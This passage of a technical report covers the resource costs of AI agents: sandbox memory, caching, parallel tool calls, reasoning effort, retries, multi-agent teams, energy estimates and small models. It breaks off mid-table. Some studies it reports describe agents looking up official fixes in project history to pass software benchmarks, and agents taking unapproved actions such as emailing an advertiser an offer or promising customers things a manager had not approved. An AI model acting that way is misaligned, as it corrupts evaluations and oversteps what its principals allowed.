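Memory use varies just as much. The median sandbox needed about 0.8 GB at its peak, but one reached 28 GB while compiling and testing software. A server with 256 GB of memory could hold 320 sandboxes of the median size but only nine at the highest peak. The peaks are brief, so a provider can fit far more than nine sandboxes on the server if it can move or delay some when several grow at once. A laptop has no such flexibility, so an agent running on one may be unable to compile a large project even if it uses a small model,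 though the developer would face the same limit without an agent.

Agents also increase the demand for ordinary processors, because many of them may need to compile or test software at the same time. In one experiment, eight Codex agents installed the same program in separate sandboxes. The job took an average of 54 seconds when each agent had 16 processors reserved for it, and 66 seconds when all eight shared 128 processors, because the agents interfered with each other. Reserving processors makes each agent faster, but leaves those processors unused while the agent waits for its model.

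The sandbox can become the main expense. Chang and colleagues estimated that, at public cloud prices, it accounted for over 99 percent of the machine-learning agent's bill. This is an extreme case, because the agent's experiments needed accelerators as well as ordinary processors.

### Moving idle sandboxes out of memory

Most sandboxes in real use are idle most of the time. In the median session of the deployed coding agent, the model and tools were working only 20 percent of the time. The rest was spent waiting, for example for a person to approve an action or send a new instruction. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, but some lasted all night, and the sandbox stayed allocated during all of them.

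While an agent waits, a provider can delete its KV cache but not its sandbox, which contains edited files and installed software that the agent needs when it resumes. The provider can instead save the sandbox to disk and restore it later, which frees memory without losing the work.

Chang and colleagues tried this with a coding agent while it waited for its model. Once a model call had lasted longer than a set time, their software moved the sandbox out of memory, then restored it before the next command. Average memory use fell to less than a quarter and peak use to about half, while tasks took at most 0.5 percent longer. The experiment did not include pauses by users, which last much longer. The provider could free memory for more of the time during these pauses, but it would have to predict when the user will return or accept a delay when they do.

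### Reusing search results

Different users' agents often send the same query to a search engine. One of the deployed agents, which answered questions by searching the web, made 373,678 searches in a day. The 27 percent of distinct queries that occurred more than once accounted for 67.3 percent of all searches. Searches took 1.35 seconds on average and made up 35 percent of the time in the median session.

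A provider can store search results and return them when another agent sends the same query. Based on the figures above, about 55 percent of the searches repeated an earlier one, so stored results could have replaced at most that share of the day's searches. Chang and colleagues calculated that keeping results for ten minutes would have removed 35.2 percent of the repeated searches, or about 19 percent of all searches, and saved 27 of the 140 hours that the agents spent searching.

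Keeping results longer would save more, but agents would receive older information, which matters for a question about share prices but hardly for one about history. The provider also has to keep results from private sources separate, so that one customer's agent never receives another's data.

The same method works for web pages, with a smaller effect. In a deployed office assistant, keeping fetched pages for ten minutes would have saved 16.5 percent of the time spent fetching. But in the median session that fetched pages, fetching took up only 2.9 percent of the time, so users would barely notice the saving.

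### Running calls in parallel

An agent can also save time by making several calls at once. Ten searches of 1.35 seconds each take 13.5 seconds one after another, but only about as long as the slowest one if they run together. If the model requests all ten in one step, the agent also avoids nine model calls. Calls can run together only when none depends on the result of another. An agent that needs a customer's number to look up her orders must make those two calls in sequence, although a program can make both without calling the model in between.

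Some models leave out tool calls when they request very many at once. Patel and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 began to do this when a task required more than about 70 calls in one step. When it wrote a program with a loop instead, it made all 100 calls in the largest test.

Parallel calls reduce waiting time by doing the same amount of work in a shorter period. Chang and colleagues ran a document-search system with its language model, embedding service and database on three separate machines. With ten requests at a time, sending data between the machines took 67.5 percent of the total time. Putting the database and embedding service on the same machine made the system 4.5 times as fast under heavy load and 2.8 times as fast under light load, without changing the language model.

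## What extra reasoning, retries and parallel attempts buy

Besides doing the same work faster, an agent can do more work on a task to try to get a better result. It can reason longer before each command, try again after a failure, explore several alternatives, or share the task with other agents. Each can raise the success rate, but later gains usually require more resources than earlier ones, and some of the extra work brings no improvement.

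### How the number of calls grows

The table shows how many model calls each method needs if one attempt at a task takes k steps, with examples for k = 10. The formulas for teams of agents come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | Model calls | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer reasoning | k, each with more output | 10 |
| Up to a attempts, with a written critique after each failure | ak + a − 1 | 3 attempts: 32 |
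| Tree search, with b alternatives at each of m points | About bm, plus calls to compare them | 5 alternatives at 14 points: 70 |
| n agents working separately, with one call to combine the results | nk + 1 | 4 agents: 41 |
| n agents and a coordinator, over r rounds | rnk + r | 4 agents, 3 rounds: 123 |
| n agents debating over d rounds | dnk + 1 | 4 agents, 3 rounds: 121 |

These are rough upper limits, because an attempt may end early and each agent in a team may need fewer steps.

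### Five agent designs on two older models

*The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (June 2025, last revised January 2026), by Kim and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea, compares five designs. Chain-of-Thought reasons and answers in a single model call, without tools. ReAct is the ordinary agent loop. Reflexion adds critiques and new attempts to that loop, and LATS adds a tree search. LLMCompiler plans several tool calls at once and starts running them before the plan is complete.

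The researchers used four benchmarks: questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages (HotpotQA), shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), mathematics problems (MATH) and short programs (HumanEval). They left out combinations that made no sense, such as shopping without tools. Most tests used Llama-3.1-8B.

Agents with tools made an average of 9.2 times as many model calls as Chain-of-Thought, and LATS made 71 calls per request. These figures are consistent only if the 9.2 average is not a simple mean.

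For HotpotQA, the researchers also tested the 70-billion-parameter version of the model and measured the accelerators' energy use. The table shows the most accurate setting of each design. A single chat answer used 0.32 watt-hours (Wh) with the smaller model and 2.55 Wh with the larger one.

| Model and design | Correct answers | Time per question | Energy per question | Energy relative to a chat answer |
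| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, Reflexion | 38% | 649 seconds | 41.5 Wh | 131 times |
| 8B, LATS | 80% | 381 seconds | 22.8 Wh | 72 times |
| 70B, Reflexion | 67% | 720 seconds | 348.4 Wh | 137 times |
| 70B, LATS | 82% | 306 seconds | 158.5 Wh | 62 times |

With tree search (LATS), the small model's accuracy came within two percentage points of the large model's, and it used a seventh of the energy. The choice of method mattered more than the amount of energy used, since with both models Reflexion used more energy than LATS and answered fewer questions correctly.

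Reflexion's returns also diminished quickly. An extra 8.7 seconds per question, from 16.9 to 25.6, raised accuracy by 4 points. Starting from 56 seconds, the same gain took another 269.5 seconds, 31 times as long. For LATS, trying 16 alternatives at once at each point in the search, instead of one, raised accuracy by 14.4 points and cut the average time by 196 seconds, because the search found good answers sooner. However, the simultaneous calls need more accelerator memory.

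These results come from models released in 2024, with only 50 questions per setting, so the two-point difference between the models amounts to one question. The chat answers came from ordinary conversations rather than from the same questions, so the last column compares two different kinds of use.

The energy figures are also for a server that handles one request at a time. When Kim and colleagues ran many ReAct requests together on the 8B model, the same server completed about 25 times as many HotpotQA questions per second. A busy provider would therefore use much less energy per question than the table shows. It would also use less per chat answer, so the ratios between the two might change less than the energy figures themselves.

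### Longer reasoning in current models

Many providers now let users choose how much a model reasons, with effort levels such as low, high and max. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight current models at different effort levels on two sets of exam questions and two sets of agent tasks. More effort often raised the total score, but every model also failed some command-line tasks at its highest level that it had solved at its lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high, it solved five tasks it had failed before but no longer solved eight others, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Repeated runs suggest that such losses are mostly due to chance, but a user who runs a task only once may still get one of these failures.

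Even on tasks that a model solved at every reasoning level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, its average cost rose from $0.27 at the lowest to $1.24 at the highest. The agent reasoned more in each call and made an average of 28.4 calls instead of 14.7, so it read its growing context more often.

Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort, and made 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

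Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, found a similar pattern with Kimi K3 on customer-service, software and general tool tasks:

| Change in effort | Change in tokens | Effect on success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None to low | 1.48 million fewer | Slightly higher |
| Low to high | 0.99 million more | From 69.7% to 78.4% |
| High to max | 0.80 million more | No measurable gain |

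In the last step, 81 percent of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change. The model could also have reasoned more briefly. A second model, deleting repetition and padding as the first one worked, cut the reasoning by 41 percent on software tasks, and success stayed at about 89 percent. On general tool tasks, it cut the reasoning by 46 percent, and success fell from 65.0 to 62.3 percent. This procedure does not save money, because the second model has to read every step, but it suggests developers could train models to reach the same results with less text.

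Agents can also do better when they stop reasoning once the next action is clear. In *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026), a trained stopping rule gave one model a higher success rate in a simulated shop than full reasoning did, with fewer tokens.

More effort helped in other tests. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort improved task completion for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5. Low effort did not reliably save tokens, because failed searches also use them. In one setting, an agent used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high.

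Part of the apparent benefit of extra reasoning on software benchmarks may come from models looking up the answer. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix in the project's history on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra high. Its success rate at extra high fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent when the researchers removed the history and restricted network access.

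The benefit also depends on what the task demands. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a day's work in simulated offices. Higher effort reduced failures to do something required by 30 percent, but it reduced forbidden actions, such as promising a customer something a manager had not approved, by only 10 percent.

### Retries and the need for a check

The best agent in *CoworkerBench*, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, succeeded on 68.2 percent of tasks in a single run. If it had that chance of success on every task, it would succeed at least once in three independent attempts on 97 percent of tasks, and all three times on 32 percent. The actual figures were 84.0 and 50.0 percent. The agent therefore fails some tasks almost every time, and retrying them mostly wastes money. Retries help with the roughly one-third of tasks on which it succeeded in some runs but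 not all.

A retry helps only if the agent or its user knows that the first attempt failed. A software test can show this, but models are poor judges of office work. When Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without giving them the benchmark's criteria, four of them recognised only 22 to 38 percent of the failed runs as failures. A retry also cannot undo some mistakes. In one task, an agent emailed an advertiser to offer a broadcast slot without approval.

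Where a reliable check exists, Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failure. On the command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0 percent at fixed top effort to 88.6 percent and cut its cost by 17.4 percent. A higher success rate is expected because the agent gets a second attempt whenever the first fails. The saving is more informative, but four of the eight models cost more on these tasks with this method.

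### Expensive runs and expensive agents

An agent can also use more resources without being told to. In the software tests of Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs on the same problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The most expensive runs succeeded no more often than moderately priced ones, but their extra tokens may still have been useful, because an agent that makes an early mistake may need them to recover. Tests that vary the effort setting on the same task are better evidence of whether extra tokens help.

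Agents that use more resources do not consistently produce better results. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) found that Codex and Claude Code produced work of comparable quality, at median costs of $0.60 and $4.19 per run. On one of the tasks, however, Claude Code's more expensive runs were clearly better than its cheaper ones. In *SREGym* (2026), where agents repair faults in running computer systems, an agent called Stratus came within six points of the best result with a small fraction of the tokens. The competing coding agents loaded raw monitoring data into their contexts.

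### Several agents on one task

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent whose subagents search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Opus 4 agent in Anthropic's internal tests.

Anthropic reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The factor of 4 is far below the 1,200 that Bai and colleagues measured for software repairs. Anthropic does not explain how it counts tokens, and its agents' average task may be much smaller than repairing a program.

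A team of agents uses almost four times as many tokens as one agent, which may explain some of its advantage. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. This is the best evidence here that using more tokens improves results, but it concerns searching, where reading more pages directly improves the chance of finding the answer. Anthropic considers most coding tasks less suited to teams of agents, because they have fewer parts that agents can do independently.

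*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* gave teams and single agents the same total number of steps, to try to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of budget. Across 260 combinations of models, designs and benchmarks, the results depended heavily on the task. On financial research, a team with a coordinator got 63.1 percent right and a single agent 34.9 percent, so teams can help even without a larger budget. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three steps, while a team used its steps to divide up the work unnecessarily.

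On software repairs, teams of agents scored 2 to 15 percent lower than a single agent. In general, adding agents tended to lower scores once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The models date from 2025 and the software results come from 20 tasks per setting, so the exact threshold may not hold for newer agents.

Multi-agent systems also need rules about when to add agents. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. The lead agent's instructions now recommend one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 subagents for a comparison, and more than 10 subagents only for complex research.

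### Step limits, budgets and early stopping

A harness can show the model how much of its budget of steps, tokens, time or money remains, instead of simply ending the run when the budget runs out. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent receives a count of tokens used and tokens left after each step, and has to plan the next step accordingly.

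The right token limit depends on the task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that on security tasks the models could solve, gains slowed sharply after about 150,000 tokens. On a harder set, the success rate had barely reached 5 percent by then.

Raising a limit mostly affects the few runs that reach it. When Kim and colleagues let ReAct take more steps, accuracy and average time soon levelled off, but the slowest 5 percent of requests kept taking longer.

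An agent that reaches its message limit on one attempt may finish within the same limit on another. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), in which agents reviewed medical evidence, repeated 42 runs that had ended at 40 messages and allowed 80 this time. Fifteen of the new runs finished within 40 messages, 20 needed more, and seven reached the 80-message limit. Retrying can therefore use fewer resources than raising the limit.

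Warning an agent that it is using up its steps, or forcing it to answer, prevents runs that use tokens and return nothing. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested these measures on 217 video questions that tended to send agents into loops. Warning the agent after it had used 65 percent of its steps reduced token use by about 12 percent. Allowing 150 steps instead of 125 did not improve accuracy.

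Stopping hopeless runs early would save more, but agents are bad at recognising them. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed runs of five models and asked each model at every step how many more resources it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. All five underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, after using 60 percent of the budget, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70 percent of the time.

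Although these warnings came late, ending a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. If failed runs account for half of an agent's tokens, this cuts the total by 14 to 32 percent. For an agent that normally solves 70 percent of its tasks, the number of tokens used per solved task then falls by at least 8 percent.

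The harness can sometimes detect a hopeless run without calling the model. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access during software tasks, agents kept trying to install packages and reach unavailable sites, and produced substantially more output. The harness can test the connection before the first model call and tell the agent that it is offline, or end the run if the task requires internet access.

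## How much electricity agents use and how it is estimated

An agent's electricity use depends on how many tokens it processes, how long its context is while it writes, and how many users share the server. Outsiders cannot meter a commercial provider's servers, so they usually estimate it from token counts. Two such estimates for the same ten weeks of an agent's work differ by a factor of 25.

### Energy for prefill, decode and the KV cache

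Energy is power multiplied by time. An accelerator that draws 700 watts for one second uses 700 joules (J), and 3,600 joules make one watt-hour (Wh).

Fortuna and colleagues calculate the energy of a model call from two rates:

energy = prefill rate × input tokens + decode rate × output tokens

With prefix caching, only new input tokens count toward the prefill energy. The decode rate, in joules per output token, is a/b + c, where a is the energy for reading the weights, shared by the b conversations in a batch, and c is the minimum each conversation needs, mainly to read its own KV cache. On an A100, the prefill rate was 0.02 to 0.03 J per token, and for Llama-3.1-8B, a was 3.3 J and c was 0.06 J. An output token therefore takes about 3.4 J for a single user and 0.11 J in a batch of 64. The formula's average error was about 10 percent.

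A fixed minimum suits short contexts, but an agent has more cache to read as its context grows. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, give a formula that includes the length of the context:

energy = A × new input tokens + B × output tokens × (all input tokens + output tokens / 2) + C × output tokens

The middle term is the energy for reading the KV cache. It includes half the output because the output joins the context one token at a time. A, B and C follow from the model's published dimensions and four coefficients fitted to measurements of 13 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on an H100. For a model left out of the fitting, the average error was 13 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, A is 0.018 J, B is 0.000034 J and C is 0.025 J.

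They applied the formula to the median Copilot call in Liu and colleagues' data, a call with 247 output tokens. The table compares this call, with and without caching, to one whose only input is the 5,000 new tokens.

| Energy for one call, Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 input tokens | 68,000, nothing cached | 68,000, of which 63,000 cached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill | 89 J | 1,208 J | 89 J |
| Reading the KV cache | 43 J | 574 J | 574 J |
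| Other work for output tokens | 6 J | 6 J | 6 J |
| Total | 138 J (0.04 Wh) | 1,788 J (0.50 Wh) | 669 J (0.19 Wh) |

Caching removes 93 percent of the prefill energy but only 63 percent of the total, because the accelerator still reads the whole cache for every output token. By this estimate, producing output takes 87 percent of the cached call's energy, but output made up only 11 percent of the cost in Zhu and colleagues' logs, so shorter output would save a larger share of the electricity than of the bill. However, the formula is based on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, so applying it to 68,000 is a long extrapolation.

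Measurements at shorter lengths confirm that caching saves more as the context grows. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, measured the electricity used by a small computer containing Nvidia's GB10 chip. A cached call used 54 percent as much energy as an uncached one at 4,000 input tokens, and only 10 percent as much near 32,000. They also interrupted agents partway through tasks with contexts of up to 7,333 tokens. Keeping the cache reduced the new input processed after the interruption by 86 percent but reduced energy use by only 8 percent, because writing output, running tools and waiting also use energy.

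Observation masking, which replaces old tool results with placeholders, can raise both energy use and cost. In *The Physical Cost of Context*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a version that kept only the five latest results. Agents read a third fewer input tokens, but the server processed seven times as many tokens from scratch and used 126 percent more energy.

### The rest of the server and the cooling

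Many studies rely on the accelerator's built-in power meter, which does not measure the rest of the server. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) metered a whole server with two Nvidia Blackwell accelerators. The server ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems.

The server drew 1,406 watts on average. The accelerators used 785 watts, the ordinary processors 333, the memory 14, and fans, power conversion and other parts 274. The accelerators' own meters therefore did not measure 44 percent of the server's electricity use. In tests with mathematics problems and chats, they missed between 41 and 45 percent.

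During tool calls, the accelerators' power fell from about 800 to 150 watts, while the processors stayed active. Running alone on the server, the agent used 58.4 J per output token, 63 times as much as the server used per token when handling 16 chat requests per second. Most of the difference comes from the lack of batching. Mathematics problems, also run one at a time but without tools, took about 29.8 J per output token, 32 times as much as the busy chat service. Tools, prefill and longer contexts account for the remaining factor of about two.

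The 44 percent may be high for a large provider, because this server has one powerful processor for each accelerator. EcoLogits, a widely used estimator, assumes that the other parts of a server with eight accelerators draw 1.2 kilowatts. If each accelerator draws 700 watts, those parts account for 18 percent of the server's total.

A data centre also needs electricity for cooling and power distribution. Its *power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is its total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means the data centre uses 20 percent more electricity than its computing equipment does. The average PUE in a 2024 industry survey was 1.56. Fortuna and colleagues estimate that sending text between agents accounts for less than 0.25 percent of the total, even over a mobile network.

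### Ten weeks of one engineer's work

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the logs of one engineer who used Claude Code from June to August 2026. The 752 requests totaled 0.99 billion tokens, of which 94.8 percent were cached tokens that the model read again, 4.9 percent were new input and 0.4 percent were output. The researchers had no access to Anthropic's servers, so they estimated the electricity use with EcoLogits and with their own formula, which they ran under three assumptions about cached tokens.

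| Method | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EcoLogits, which counts only output tokens | 9.9 kWh | 7.2 to 13.5 kWh |
| Own formula, cached tokens free | 36.8 kWh | 18.5 to 73.4 kWh |
| Own formula, cached tokens read during decode | 248 kWh | 105 to 585 kWh |
| Own formula, cached tokens processed as new input | 456 kWh | 232 to 895 kWh |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about the size of Anthropic's models, which the company does not publish. All four estimates include the electricity used by the rest of the server and by cooling.

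Ignoring input is tolerably accurate for a chatbot, whose input is short, but it gives too low an estimate for an agent, which reads about 260 cached tokens for every token it writes. Counting every token as new input gives too high an estimate. The third row best matches how a server works. In that row, reading the cache takes about 90 percent of the energy, so the result depends almost entirely on the estimate for cache reads.

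No one has validated that term for contexts this long. The researchers took it from a model they had checked on requests with 500 input and 500 output tokens, while the median call in the logs had a context of about 153,000 tokens. To test part of the reasoning, they timed three open-weight models at up to 93,000 tokens. The time per output token rose almost linearly with the context, and in two of the models it was the same whether or not the context came from the cache. This supports the idea that the accelerator reads the whole cache for each token, but it does not show how much energy the reading takes.

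Token counts taken from the logs can also be wrong. Claude Code writes a separate record for each part of a response and repeats the full token count in each, so adding up the records roughly doubles the total. When the main agent gave work to a subagent, the main agent's log included only the subagent's last model call, which understated the tokens used for that work by a factor of ten. Correcting the subagent counts raised the energy estimate by only 5 percent, because subagents did a small share of the work and mostly used Anthropic's smallest model, Haiku.

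The context grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a task, so most of what the model reread came from earlier tasks. If the engineer had started every task in a new session, the estimate would have fallen by 61 percent, from 248 to 97 kWh, although EcoLogits shows no saving. The 61 percent is an upper limit because it leaves out the electricity needed to recover information from earlier tasks.

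### How much energy it takes to read the cache

The studies give similar figures for prefill energy, with 0.018 J per token on an H100 in the SIMPLE law and 0.02 to 0.03 J per token on the older A100. Their estimates of the energy needed to read the cache disagree.

An H100 running at full power and full memory speed uses about 26 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each bit it reads. The SIMPLE law's coefficients imply about 33 picojoules per bit for Llama-3.1-8B, which is plausible for a busy accelerator. By one interpretation of its coefficients, Vartziotis and colleagues' formula uses 27 picojoules per bit for Haiku, 96 for the mid-sized Sonnet and 157 for the large Opus, even with the lowest estimates of the models' sizes. If all three values are replaced with 26, the formula's lowest total falls from 105 to 33 kWh. By the other interpretation, it falls only to 98 kWh. Vartziotis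 and colleagues conclude that their figures are probably towards the high end. Even 33 kWh is 4.6 times the lowest EcoLogits estimate.

With its fitted values, the two-rate model instead underestimates electricity use at long contexts. For the cached Copilot call in a batch of 64, it gives about 150 J, compared with 669 J from the SIMPLE law. Fortuna and colleagues' theory includes a term that grows with the context, but they fitted it as a constant. That constant, 0.06 J, matches the SIMPLE law at about 1,000 tokens of context, but at 68,000 tokens the SIMPLE law gives 2.3 J.

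The estimates for the rest of the server conflict too. It accounts for 3 percent of the energy before cooling in Vartziotis and colleagues' formula, and 44 percent in Luo and colleagues' measurements. The gap comes partly from differences in servers and batching, and partly from the formula's high figure for cache reading, which lowers the share of everything else.

Researchers could settle most of this by metering a server at its power inlet while it replays agent sessions with an open-weight model. They would keep the output length fixed and vary the context from 5,000 to 150,000 tokens at several batch sizes. The increase in energy use with context length would show how much energy it takes to read the cache. Only providers could run this experiment on commercial models, whose cache layouts are secret.

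### A range for one coding task

Even for similar tasks, energy measurements can differ by a factor of 1,600. Luo and colleagues measured 830 Wh per SWE-bench task, while Yu and colleagues measured 0.5 Wh per attempt with the same 27-billion-parameter model on tasks from the same benchmark. Energy is power multiplied by time, and Luo and colleagues counted 92 times as much power over tasks that took 18 times as long (35 minutes instead of two).

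Yu and colleagues ran their agent on a small desktop computer, with 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights and speculative decoding. They counted only the accelerator's power above its idle level and stopped the agent after 32 model calls. Panigrahy and colleagues measured an idle power of 47.8 watts on a computer with the same chip. Over two minutes, this idle power adds about 1.6 Wh, three times the energy Yu and colleagues counted.

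Only 30 of Yu and colleagues' 100 attempts solved the problem, so each solution took 1.7 Wh, including the energy used by failed attempts. Counting energy per success can change which method looks best. In Panigrahy and colleagues' tests of one type of tool failure late in a task, agents used 1,208 J per run if they continued and 1,295 J if they repeated the interrupted part. But repeating it raised the number of successes from 24 to 27 out of 30, which lowered the energy per success from 1,510 J to 1,439 J.

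Neither 0.5 nor 830 Wh describes a typical provider, which serves many users on large accelerators. The SIMPLE law allows a rough estimate for the 50-step task from the section on growing contexts, under these assumptions:

- The context grows from 10,000 to 98,200 tokens, and the server keeps the whole cache between steps.
- The model writes 250 tokens per step.
- The model uses all its parameters for every token and runs at 16 bits on busy H100s.
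- The accelerators use between 56 percent of the server's electricity, as Luo and colleagues measured, and 82 percent, as EcoLogits' figures imply.
- The PUE is 1.2.
- The total leaves out training, the network, and the computer that runs the tools.

| Basis | Energy per coding task |
| --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues, measured: small computer, accelerator only, idle power excluded | 0.5 Wh |
| SIMPLE law, Llama-3.1-8B | 10 to 15 Wh |
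| SIMPLE law, dimensions of Llama-2-70B | 31 to 46 Wh |
| EcoLogits, average of the engineer's tasks | 13 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, lowest model sizes, 26 picojoules per bit | 45 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, central estimate | 330 Wh |
| Luo and colleagues, measured: whole server for one agent, no cooling of the building | 830 Wh |

A reasonable estimate for such a task on a busy server is therefore about 10 to 50 Wh, or roughly 30 to 200 times the 0.24 to 0.31 Wh that published studies give for a median chatbot prompt. The upper end extrapolates the SIMPLE law to a model almost eight times as large as any it was fitted to. A model with a more compact KV cache could use less, since reading the cache accounts for 75 to 92 percent of the accelerators' energy in these two calculations. An agent running alone on a large server could use hundreds of watt-hours.

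## Replacing a large model with a small one

A model with fewer parameters uses less memory, time and electricity per token, so replacing a large model with a small one can lower most of an agent's requirements. The replacement helps only if the agent still completes its tasks. In June 2025, researchers at the chip company Nvidia argued that small models are good enough for most of the work agents do.

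### The case for small models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user. In the paper's account, an agent's harness gives the model long instructions and then has it do one of a few tasks, such as choosing a tool, filling in the tool's inputs or summarising a document in a fixed format. Most of these calls are narrow and repetitive. The paper argues that a small model trained for one of these tasks could do it just as well as a general model, and more predictably, because a general model has been trained on many output formats and occasionally uses the wrong one, which breaks the software that reads its output.

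"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and arithmetic to run as one with 7 billion. That is close to the ratio of the parameter counts, so the estimate applies to large models that use all their weights for every token, which many newer ones don't. Compared with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token, a 7-billion-parameter model saves little arithmetic on input and about half on output, though it needs less than a hundredth of the memory.

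Belcak and colleagues would keep a large model for open conversation and general reasoning. They estimate that small models could reliably handle about 60 percent of the model calls in MetaGPT, an agent system that imitates a software company; 40 percent in Open Operator, a workflow agent; and 70 percent in Cradle, which operates programs through their screens. These estimates come from judging what the calls involve, not from running the agents with small models.

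Nvidia has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells graphics cards that run small models, and the paper cites the company's own small models and serving software as evidence. The researchers state that the views are their own. Nvidia also sells the data-centre accelerators that large models need, so it is unclear whether the company would gain if everyone followed the paper's advice.

### Converting an agent

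The paper gives a procedure for moving an existing agent to small models:

1. Log the agent's model calls, except those that converse with the user. Record the inputs, the outputs and the contents of tool calls, and restrict access to the logs.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal or confidential information.
3. Group similar calls with clustering software. One group might extract data, and another might summarise a certain kind of document.
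4. Choose candidate small models for each group according to their abilities, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each model, which means training it further on the examples from its group.
6. Retrain the small models, and the router that distributes calls among them, as new data come in.

The agent has to run on the large model first, because that model's outputs become the training data. Its mistakes become training data too, unless the developer keeps only examples from tasks that succeeded. The agent also has to handle many requests to produce enough examples. Zhu and colleagues found 8.8 model calls per request. At that rate, collecting 10,000 examples of one kind of call would take more than 1,100 requests, even if every call were of that kind.

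### Errors over many steps

One bad step can make an agent fail a task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a task needs n correct steps in a row, the chance of success is pⁿ.

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |

A model that scores 99 percent on single calls completes a 50-step task nearly eight times as often as one that scores 95 percent.

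The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. In practice, a failed test or an error message often lets an agent repair its mistake. If the agent with 95 percent success per step repaired four out of five errors, 1 percent of its steps would stay wrong, and it would succeed on 61 percent of the 50-step tasks. A small model's ability to detect its own errors can therefore matter as much as its error rate.

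A small model can also retry tasks it fails. Suppose each attempt costs a twentieth as much as with the large model. If the small model succeeds at 95 percent of steps, it needs an average of 13 attempts to complete a 50-step task, while a large model that succeeds at 99 percent needs 1.7. The small model is still cheaper per completed task, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 20. At 90 percent per step, it needs 194 attempts and costs almost six times as much as the large model. Even these estimates favor the small model, because they assume that a reliable check detects every failure, that failed attempts do no damage and that the small model can eventually solve every task.

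### Difficult cases and idle servers

Belcak and colleagues discuss the objection that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. They reply that developers can fine-tune the small model, let it reason for longer, and break complex problems into parts so simple that general understanding hardly matters.

The last reply leaves open which model breaks the problem into parts. That step often takes general ability, especially when something unexpected happens. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, also recommend small models as the default, but would still use large ones for complex code repairs across big projects, questions that require a lot of knowledge a search can't supply, and safety-critical decisions in unfamiliar situations.

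The other main objection is economies of scale. A provider can keep one large model busy with requests from thousands of customers, while a company's specialised small model may be idle most of the day. Belcak and colleagues accept the objection as valid and consider the matter undecided. Fortuna and colleagues found that a batch of 64 cuts the energy per output token about 30-fold, so a small model that serves one user at a time could lose its whole energy advantage over a large model on a busy server.

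### Small models running agents alone

*TinyLLM* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right function with the right inputs and makes no call when no function fits. In the multi-turn part, the model has to keep making correct calls over a longer exchange. The study focuses on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters but also includes two slightly larger ones.

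| Model | Parameters | Overall score | Multi-turn score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
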